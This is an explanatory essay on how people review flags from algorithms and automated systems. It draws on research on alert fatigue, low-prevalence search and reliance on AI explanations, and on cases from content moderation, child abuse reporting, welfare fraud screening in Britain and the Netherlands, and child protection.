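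A drop in attention as alerts multiply would be better evidence of fatigue. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them and reported a greater loss of vigilance than nurses who got fewer than 10. Both findings fit alert fatigue, but they could have another cause. Patients who take many medicines trigger many warnings, including some about combinations their doctors chose deliberately.

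One large hospital's software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which left about four per admission that mattered. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted the new ones more readily. If the redesign kept all four important alerts, their share of all alerts rose from about one in twelve to about one in three.

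### Rare targets

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when no software is involved. In a simulated baggage search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards.

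People miss more targets when targets are rare partly because they adopt a stricter criterion for saying "yes". *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they say "yes" less often, so both their correct detections and their false alarms fall. That is sensible if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but missing a weapon is usually far worse than opening a harmless suitcase. People also decide faster that nothing is there and look at fewer of the objects in each image. A stricter criterion can't explain these changes, because it concerns how people judge what they have seen.

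A flagging system should reduce this problem for the cases it flags. At the invented welfare agency, 1% of all claims are fraudulent, compared with 14% of those in the queue. Only 0.2% of unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a reviewer who checked them in a separate pile would soon stop expecting fraud. This is another reason to mix the random sample into the ordinary queue.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only adding short bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right improved the detection of rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. Planting known cases in a queue is a good way to measure reviewers' accuracy but may do less to improve it. *Comparing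 Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting such cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments on whether people would rely on a statistical model. Participants first saw forecasts from the model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their reward would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in the person after the same mistake.

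People in the life-support experiments became more careful after seeing the aid fail, but Dietvorst's participants overreacted to the errors they saw and gave up the algorithm's better forecasts. Dietvorst's experiments don't show how often aversion to algorithms makes reviewers dismiss correct flags, because participants had to choose one forecaster in advance, while a reviewer can look at the evidence in each file.

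A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. An agency could let reviewers adjust a risk score within narrow limits, though some adjustments would make the score worse.

Removing false flags from an agency's queue reduces alert fatigue and also makes true cases less rare in the queue. If reviewers then did better, the agency could not tell whether fatigue or rarity had been the problem. It could test for algorithm aversion by telling some reviewers that a colleague had picked out the cases.

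### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

It is reasonable to ignore an alert if the expected benefit of checking it is smaller than the cost:

precision × harm prevented < cost of checking

If one in 200 alerts of a certain type matters and each check takes two minutes, staff spend 400 minutes for each alert that matters. That is a good use of their time if the alert prevents a death, but not if it prevents a mild rash. A doctor can also reasonably ignore an alert about a problem they already know about and have dealt with.

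People dismiss useful alerts along with the useless ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook the true ones. If a type of alert isn't worth checking, it would be safer for the hospital to switch it off than to let hundreds of doctors learn to ignore it.

### More flags than reviewers can read

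The cost of checking one flag includes the other flags that the reviewer could have read instead. Let N be the number of new flags a day, R the number of reviewers, T the minutes each spends on reviews in a day and m the minutes a file takes. If there are more flags than the reviewers can handle, then:

unread flags per day = N − (R × T / m)

Suppose the invented agency's 5,750 flags arrive over a month of 20 working days, or about 288 a day. The agency has ten reviewers, who each spend six hours a day on files and need 20 minutes per file. They can read 180 files a day, so about 108 go unread. By the end of the month there are 2,150 unread files, which would take the team about 12 working days to clear even if no new ones arrived.

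The agency can hire more reviewers, review each file faster, raise the threshold or choose which files to leave unreviewed. The table uses the same bell curves as the earlier threshold table. The last column includes the 200 frauds the model misses at the original threshold.

| What the agency does | Files opened in the month | Frauds in files nobody opens (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers take files in order of arrival | 3,600 | 499 |
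| Ten reviewers take the highest scores first | 3,600 | 277 |
| Ten reviewers, with the threshold raised to flag 1% of honest claims | 1,554 | 436 |
| Sixteen reviewers | 5,750 | 200 |
| Ten reviewers spend 12.5 minutes on each file | 5,750 | 200 |

If the queue is ranked by score, reviewers read 222 frauds that would otherwise go unread, with no extra staff. Shorter reviews appear to work as well as hiring more reviewers only because the table counts files opened. Reviewers with 12.5 minutes per file may not have time to phone a claimant, and if the queue keeps growing and an agency cuts the time again, they will end up rubber-stamping the flags.

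If the agency holds payments until review, as DWP does, most of the people whose files go unread are honest claimants waiting for money.

### How posts reach a moderator

Content moderation means deciding which posts break a platform's rules. File matching finds copies of material that somebody has already judged. Software converts each file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known banned files. *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), a ruling by the US federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, describes how Google uses this method to detect child abuse images. If the hash of a suspicious file is on Google's list, Google can report the file without anybody opening it. Otherwise, an employee looks at the file and may add its hash to the list.

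Matching cannot recognise a new image, so platforms also use classifiers, which estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. User reports can catch violations that the software misses, such as an insult that only the victim's classmates would understand. Tumblr combines all three methods. Its owner, Automattic, promises in its document *Digital Services Act* that a person will review any report a user sends.

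Meta's ranking uses potential harm, speed of sharing and likelihood of a violation, and one way to combine these is to multiply them. Suppose two posts are spreading equally fast. One is 90% likely to be spam, with a harm of 1, and the other is 30% likely to be a threat, with a harm of 50. The expected harm is 0.9 for the spam and 15 for the threat, so reviewers see the possible threat first, although it is less likely to be a violation. A queue ranked this way will have more false flags near the top than one ranked by likelihood alone. It also puts bullying in a small group near the bottom, because few people share it, and the victim's report goes unread if reviewers never get that far.

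### Decisions that no longer wait for a person

At Meta, AI is taking over the reviewer's job as well as the flagging. In June 2026, the company said AI was already doing 50% of its content review, according to an Axios report cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives the goal as more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year. When a language model makes the final decision on a post, the system is no longer only flagging cases, even if the post first went through the same queue.

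Employees told The Guardian in November that the change had gone badly. They described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports complaints that the AI misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get wrong removals reversed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting on violating content, and found 10% more violations.

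Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers are wrong 10% of the time in every language, while the AI is wrong 8% of the time in languages that make up 90% of posts and 15% of the time in the rest. The AI's overall error rate is then 8.7%, 13% lower than the humans', but people who post in the less common languages face 50% more errors than before. Separate error rates for each language would be a better test of the two accounts than an average.

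In the first half of 2026, Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content and found over 97% of them before any user reported them, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Unveils New AI Tools To Combat Child Sexual Exploitation Online*. That percentage is a share of the content Meta acted on, so it excludes material that neither the software nor a user noticed.

### What European records add

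The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to tell users why they removed or restricted a post. Since September 2023 the European Commission has collected these explanations, called statements of reasons, in a public database. Each statement records whether the decision was fully automated or involved a person.

Adding up all the statements is misleading. Maynard analysed the database in 2026 and found that Google Shopping alone files the large majority of them, hundreds of millions a month, mostly for product listings outside the scope of its marketplace. If 90 of every 100 statements were automatic delistings and people had made the other ten decisions, the database would show 90% automation even though software had removed no social media posts. The automated share is informative only for one platform and one type of content at a time. Comparing platforms by content type became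 easier in 2026, when they published their first transparency reports in a common format. The European Commission notes that the categories in these reports now match those in the database, so outsiders can look for inconsistencies between the two.

The statements include dates but not how long a reviewer looked at a post. Paul Barrett of New York University made a rough estimate in 2020 that Facebook's reviewers, who numbered about 15,000, handled three million posts a day. That is 200 each, or less than two and a half minutes per post in an eight-hour shift. The average includes obvious spam as well as posts that need careful reading.

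The reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is a poor estimate of the share of removals that are wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty users appeal, and the platform restores 30 of the wrongly removed posts. The reversal rate is 60%, but only 10% of removals were wrong, and 70 wrongly removed posts stay down. If appealing became harder and only the most determined users tried, the reversal rate could rise while the number of corrected mistakes fell.

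Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body, but that body cannot judge whether the platform was right without seeing the post. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, says that platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts.

### Reports of child abuse images

Some flags go to a chain of reviewers outside the company. US law requires online companies that become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse that passes reports to police around the world. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports containing 61.8 million files in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Companies sent all but about 170,000 of the reports.

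NCMEC therefore has a capacity problem of its own. It marks a report as a "referral" if the company has supplied enough information for police to act on, and as "informational" if it hasn't or if the image is already circulating widely. More than 10% of the companies' reports in 2025 didn't contain enough information to tell where the offence happened. Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million reports with no actionable information (NCMEC, *The Work Never Stops*, 2026). According to Lawfare, a significant but unknown share of reports concern memes that meet the legal definition of abuse material, and companies often fail to mark them as memes. Police usually give these reports low priority, but someone has to identify them first.

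NCMEC's software recognises files that its analysts have already labelled, so the analysts can concentrate on new ones. Only 48% of the images reported in 2025 were unique. Staff and software picked out 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

A correct flag can still go unread after it is passed on. In September 2019 Google reported 156 files from one account. NCMEC sent the report to a sheriff's office in Virginia, which left it for six months, according to the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026). An investigator then found that the internet address belonged to a home in another part of the state and passed the report on. By the time police there searched the home, the user had moved to North Carolina. Officers found his collection in December 2020, more than 14 months after Google's report.

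### A father's medical photographs

False flags can also lead to police investigations. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported the case of a San Francisco father whose toddler had a painful swelling in the genital area. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and the father took them with his phone, which copied them to his Google account. Google's software flagged them, and two days later the company disabled the account. It also reported him to NCMEC, and the police opened an investigation. The investigator obtained and read his Google data and concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account, which held his emails, contacts and family photographs.

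A classifier flagged the photographs, which were new and so could not have matched the hash of a known image. Google's procedure was for a person to confirm such a flag before reporting it, but the reviewer would have seen the same picture of a child's genitals that the classifier had flagged. The evidence that explained the picture was in the messages to the doctor. The police investigator corrected the mistake because he looked at more than the image, but his decision could not overturn Google's.

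### Whether anyone had opened the file

In American courts, the legality of a police search can depend on whether a company employee looked at the file before reporting it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before they search private files. It does not bind private companies, so police may repeat a company's search without a warrant, as long as they don't go significantly beyond it. Judges disagree about whether a hash match counts as a search by the company.

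In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an officer opened email attachments without a warrant after Google's software had matched them, though no Google employee had viewed them. The Ninth Circuit held that his search went further than Google's and violated the user's rights. The Second Circuit agreed in a 2024 case, reasoning that Google had learned only the file's hash value, while the police learned exactly what the image showed.

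The Fourth Circuit joined them in the Lowers case. Google's reviewers had opened 31 of the 156 files, and a detective opened at least three of the others without a warrant. The court ruled that she had needed a warrant, but it upheld the conviction because her search was too weakly linked to the evidence found months later.

The Eleventh Circuit took the opposite view in July 2026, as the Fifth and Sixth Circuits had before it. It reasoned that a Google employee had already judged the same file in another user's account, and the match only meant that a second person didn't need to confirm that judgment. The court cited estimates that the chance of two different files sharing a hash is less than one in a billion.

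A hash match is strong evidence that two files are the same, provided the software looks only for exact copies. Google's affidavit in the Lowers case says that its matching finds "exact or very similar" images, and the Fourth Circuit had no evidence of how often it confuses different ones. Even an accurate match doesn't show that the first reviewer judged the image correctly, and if that person was wrong, every later match repeats the mistake. NCMEC guards against this by having analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list it shares with companies.

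Whether a platform's staff have viewed a flagged file affects how quickly police can act. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, platforms often don't indicate whether anyone viewed a file, and neither NCMEC nor police can then open it without a warrant. Having staff open every match would remove this obstacle, but they would have to look at many more images of abuse.

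The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open whether a company's search needs any human involvement. A classifier's flag on a new image would raise that question directly, because nobody has ever judged the file. The Supreme Court has had several chances to intervene. Michael Gasper lost in Wisconsin's highest court in January 2026. According to that ruling, published by FindLaw, nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had viewed his video. The U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists his petition for the justices' conference of 28 September. In a separate case, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, ask whether accepting a company's terms of service allows the government to search a user's files without a warrant.

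## What reviewers of welfare fraud flags are told

Welfare agencies decide what their reviewers see, including how much they learn about the flag. An agency can tell a reviewer that software flagged a claim, what the claim scored and which features raised the score.

At the invented agency, 14% of all flagged claims are fraudulent, but the chance of fraud can vary greatly with the score. On the same bell curves as before, a claim that only just crosses the threshold has about a 3% chance of being fraudulent, while a claim with a score that only one honest claim in 1,000 exceeds has about a 50% chance. A reviewer who cannot see the scores can tell these two claims apart only by reading the files.

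Reviewers can also misuse the score, for example by counting the market trader's irregular cash deposits twice, once as part of the score and again as separate evidence. Telling the reviewer that the deposits raised the score could prevent this and prompt her to check the invoices. It could also convince her that the deposits are enough to decide the case.

### High scores without reasons in the Netherlands

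From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits an official should check by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored each application on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials received the highest-scoring applications but no information about why the scores were high.

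The officials had a reason to be suspicious but could not judge whether it was a good one. If the screen had shown that an applicant's foreign nationality had raised her score, an official could at least have disregarded that part of the score or complained about the model.

The model was only one part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The rules were also so harsh that a missing signature on a childcare contract let the authorities reclaim everything a family had received, and they had to recover enough money to pay for their anti-fraud operation. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

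A Dutch government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), found no sign that officials treated applicants more harshly because the model had marked them as risky. It compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 that had reached officials in other ways. Officials telephoned the applicant or a third party, such as a nursery, in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. When childcare applicants did not fully answer a letter asking for information, officials sent a reminder in 71 of 221 of the model's cases and 14 of 197 of the others. If officials did not send a reminder, they went straight to cutting or stopping the benefit.

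The other applications also came from groups that the authorities considered high-risk, which weakens the comparison. Officials may have been harsh towards both because both were labelled high-risk. The study also found that its comparison group for rent benefits was unsuitable, and it did not examine whether individual decisions were right.

Still, the results suggest that better explanations alone would not have prevented the scandal. Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected, so they did not confirm every flag. But when the rules punish a missing signature so severely, an official can read the whole file, apply the rules correctly and still ruin an honest family. The model determined which families faced this treatment, and selected many single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality.

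Accounts differ on what happened to payments during a review. Amnesty International reports that the authorities suspended the benefits of parents the model selected. The government study reports that new applicants had to wait, while people who had asked to change an existing benefit kept receiving the old amount.

### Hiding the flag in Britain

DWP also doesn't tell employees why its advances model referred a case, and it withholds the score and the fact that a model made the referral. The queue includes control cases, partly to stop employees from assuming that every request they receive is suspicious. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, describes a similar arrangement. Foxglove spent three years investigating a DWP algorithm that it suspected of targeting disabled people, and learned that caseworkers saw no risk scores and received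 a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. The group concluded that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of their reviews.

That conclusion is fair for any one review, but the algorithm can still affect a group's chances of losing money. If employees wrongly refuse 5% of honest requests whatever their source, a group the model flags twice as often will have about twice as many wrongful refusals from flagged cases.

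The control cases disguise the flags well only if there are enough of them. If the invented agency added 575 unflagged claims to its 5,750 flagged ones, about 13% of the mixed queue would be fraudulent, and a reviewer could still assume that almost any file had been flagged. Adding as many unflagged claims as flagged ones would lower the fraudulent share to 7%, but it would double the workload and delay thousands more honest people.

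Hiding the flag can also lead employees to spend time on the wrong documents, because they do not know why a request is in front of them. They cannot report that a particular risk factor keeps leading to wrong flags, so somebody else has to look for such patterns in the results.

### Three times better than chance

DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. It calculates this by dividing the share of flagged requests that employees refuse by the share they refuse in a sample of high-risk and low-risk requests. DWP says it combines the two kinds "in equal proportions", which probably means that it samples the same fraction of each, so that the mixture resembles all requests. If the sample were half high-risk and half low-risk, its refusal rate would be at least half the rate for flagged requests, and the ratio could not exceed 2.

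The figure of 2.9 may be the model's precision (the share of its flags that are right) divided by the base rate (the share of all requests that are fraudulent). The ratio for the invented agency's model is about 14. Reviewers can't tell from a ratio of 2.9 alone how many flags are right, because that also depends on the base rate. If 1% of requests were fraudulent, about 3% of flags would be right, and if 10% were fraudulent, 29% would be.

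The figure also depends on the employees' judgement. DWP counts a flag as correct if an employee refuses payment, so wrongly refusing a flagged request makes the model look more accurate. Even a model that can't detect fraud could get the same result. Suppose 2% of requests are fraudulent, whether or not the model flags them, and employees refuse all of these. Suppose they also refuse 1% of the honest requests in the random sample and 6.8% of the honest requests that the model flags, perhaps because the features that trigger flags also make employees suspicious. They would then refuse 8.7% of the flagged requests and 3.0% of the sample, a ratio of 2.9.

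Mistakes can also make a good model look worse. If 1% of all requests are fraudulent and employees wrongly refuse 1% of honest requests in both groups, a model whose flags are right 4.8% of the time will again appear to be 2.9 times as effective as chance, when it is actually 4.8 times as effective. Hiding the flags makes this kind of mistake more likely than the first, but employees may still suspect the same requests that the model flags. To find out how often employees are wrong, DWP would need to investigate some of the requests they decided more thoroughly.

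The savings also depend on employees' decisions. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that employees refused about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. DWP did not say whether that was more than the model had cost. Fraud on advances has fallen by much more than this since 2020, but DWP's top official attributes most of the fall to other controls.

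### Who gets flagged

DWP's fairness assessment covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares each group with a reference group on how likely the model is to flag a request and how likely an employee is to then refuse it. A figure of 2 means the outcome is twice as likely as in the reference group.

| Group | Reference group | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag ends in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
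| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 is less important than it looks, because people aged 66 and over made only 0.1% of the requests. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are more troubling, because the model flagged their requests 2.8 times as often as those of people aged 35 to 44, but employees were much less likely to find a reason to refuse them. DWP accepts that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for older groups and said it would retrain the model.

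DWP treats a result as good if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. This test is weak because couples pass it even though the model flagged them almost as often as single claimants, and their flags were only about a quarter as likely as those on single claimants to end in refusal.

The model flagged non-UK nationals much more often than UK nationals, so an honest request from a non-UK national was much more likely to be delayed, even though flags on the two groups were about equally likely to end in refusal. The median delay was only a day, and DWP considers the overall concern about unfair treatment minimal.

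DWP could not test for differences by race or sex because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's complaint to Parliament that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained that analysis under freedom of information law.

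The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain after Brexit, looked into the model and decided in August 2026 to take no further action. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP showed its staff classified information, which assured them that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA also concluded that EU citizens were at no greater risk of disadvantage.

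A model that doesn't use nationality can still flag foreigners more often, because other features can be associated with nationality. DWP's figures show that this model did so. The IMA may still be right about EU citizens, who are only some of Britain's non-UK nationals, or it may not count a short delay as a disadvantage. Outsiders cannot check this because the evidence is classified.

In October 2026 an MP asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld and how the rates differed between groups. DWP gave no figures and replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). This fits the advances model only if an employee's check before payment does not count as a fraud investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026)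 reports that by November DWP was also testing AI to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair flag

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes of the childcare scandal. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city chose a type of model whose scores are comparatively easy to explain. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public register of algorithms, describes a process in which one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. The city gave staff instructions and training to keep them from trusting the model too much.

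The first version was biased anyway. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives test results for the original model that show how much depends on the definition of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
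| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

In Amsterdam, non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be investigated needlessly, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. If the true rate of problems differs between two groups, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen another. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation burdens the person. By that standard, DWP's model treats non-UK nationals unequally, even though its flags on them are about as likely to end in refusal as its flags on UK nationals.

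The city corrected the bias by changing how much weight each past case had in training. It then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias came back in the opposite direction, and Dutch applicants and women were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people for investigation than the old process did, but it was not noticeably better at finding the applications that needed it.

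The threshold probably caused part of this. More than half of the past cases used for training had been labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally picked out only about 7% of recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it has no simple explanation for the reversed bias.

In November 2023 the city official responsible for welfare stopped the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), he later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. Instead, the city went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and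 Dutch nationals more often.

Having three employees handle each case in turn could not have saved the pilot. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and clearing an applicant afterwards does not undo the visit. Only the first employee could have prevented that harm, by checking the flag before the investigation began.

Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Journalists who rebuilt the model found that being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's score, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city eventually suspended the model.

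Some critics think no redesign would be enough. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration, and lists human review among the insufficient safeguards. A government that keeps using flags still has to decide how to present them to reviewers, and the best evidence on that comes from experiments on other tasks.

### Judging the case first

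An agency could have reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the score or the reasons for it. The flag then cannot influence their first reading of the file.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Radiologists who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer first seems to protect people from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to all advice.

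That trade-off suits a fraud queue better than a radiology clinic. At the invented agency, six in seven flags are wrong, so a reviewer does less damage by giving them too little weight than too much. If recording a provisional decision and revisiting it added two minutes to a 20-minute review, the agency's ten reviewers would read about 164 files a day instead of 180.

### Giving reasons

Explanations, the obvious remedy for the Dutch officials' ignorance, often make people more willing to accept an AI's answer without making them better at spotting its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations did not improve their joint accuracy, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation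 whether or not it was correct.

Lai and Tan (2019) tested the effects of showing people a model's reasons and showing them its answer in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people do barely better than chance. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model, without showing its answer, improved their accuracy only slightly. Showing the answer improved their accuracy by more than 20% in relative terms. But the model was much better than the participants at this task, so following it was a good strategy, whereas following every flag at the invented agency would penalise 4,950 honest people.

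Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people, in which a simulated AI suggested routes through mazes. People relied less on wrong suggestions when the task was hard and the explanation made checking a suggestion much easier than solving the maze. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced reliance.

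The explanation "irregular cash deposits" is therefore useful in the market trader's case only if the reviewer can easily compare the deposits with her invoices. A list of risk factors such as her age or postcode would give the reviewer nothing to check, though it might help an auditor find discrimination.

### Making reviewers stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of slowing people down in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken as a group, these participants accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than people who were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation.

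Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this problem most. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't, so the reviewers who most need them may benefit less than others.

A 30-second pause would take only nine minutes a day from each of the invented agency's reviewers. But a reviewer with 200 files to close can work on another file during the pause, and unlike the participants in a short experiment, she will encounter the same pause thousands of times.

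### Planting test cases

Airports test baggage screeners by having software insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The screener learns straight away whether she noticed the weapon. A welfare agency could do the same for its fraud reviewers, using files whose correct answer it already knows.

DWP's control cases show how the model compares with random selection, but they cannot reveal an employee's mistakes because nobody knows the right answer for each case in advance.

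Suppose the invented agency gives each reviewer one honest and one fraudulent test file a day. Over a month of 20 working days, Anna would wrongly penalise about two of her 20 honest test files and Ben about 12. That difference is very unlikely to be luck. Their results on the fraudulent files would be about the same, so the agency needs the honest files to tell the two reviewers apart.

The test files would take up 400 of the 3,600 reviews that the ten reviewers can do in a month. If they opened files in order of arrival, they would find about 50 fewer frauds. The test files also have to look real, because reviewers who recognise a test will be more careful with it than with ordinary cases.

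Evidence from visual search and breast screening suggests that test cases alone may not make reviewers much more accurate. An agency could still use the results to decide whom to retrain, or to find out whether most of its reviewers misjudge the same kind of honest claim.

### Adding a second reviewer

Breast screening has the most evidence on second reviewers. Taylor and Potts (2008) combined earlier studies in *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography*. When two people read each scan and had a procedure for settling disagreements, the odds of detecting a cancer were about 8% higher than with one reader, and the odds of calling a woman back for more tests were about 6% lower. The gains are modest, but without that procedure, a second reader might be expected to find more cancers only by raising more false alarms.

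At the invented agency, the gain could be much larger. Suppose a second reviewer as good as Anna checks the 1,215 claims Anna would confirm, and the agency penalises a claimant only if both agree. If their mistakes are independent, the agency would penalise about 50 honest people instead of 495, and catch 648 frauds instead of 720. It would need 21% more reviews.

If both reviewers make the same mistakes, the agency pays for the extra reviews and still penalises 495 honest people. Working in pairs did not protect people from automation bias in Skitka's flight simulator, where both members saw the same computer aid. An agency should therefore hide the first reviewer's decision from the second and mix some claims the first reviewer cleared into those the second reviews.

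## Whether people and flags do better together in child welfare

A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the model adds little to it. Complementarity means that a person and a system together decide better than either would alone. It requires the person to have knowledge the model lacks and to be able to tell when it should change the decision.

Many studies only compare people who have a system's help with people who don't. That sets a lower bar, because the system might have done better still without them. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right and an unaided reviewer gets 700 right. The reviewer now starts from the model's answers and overrides 100 of them. If 60 of her overrides are right, she corrects 60 mistakes, introduces 40 and ends up with 820 right decisions. If only 40 are right, she ends up with 780. That is still better than she did unaided, but she should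 have left the model's answers alone. In general:

accuracy together = M + v × (2q − 1)

A reviewer and a model together are more accurate than the model alone only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, as in child protection, the harm that overrides prevent and cause matters more than how many of them are right.

### How the Allegheny tool works

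The most studied child protection tool is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), state law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. Call screeners decide whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly allege neglect and make up 85% of those in the study.

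A screener reads the allegation and the family's history, then runs the tool. The tool uses records on everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, court cases, time in jail and the child's birth record, but it doesn't use race. For each child, it predicts how likely a court is to remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. It converts that prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

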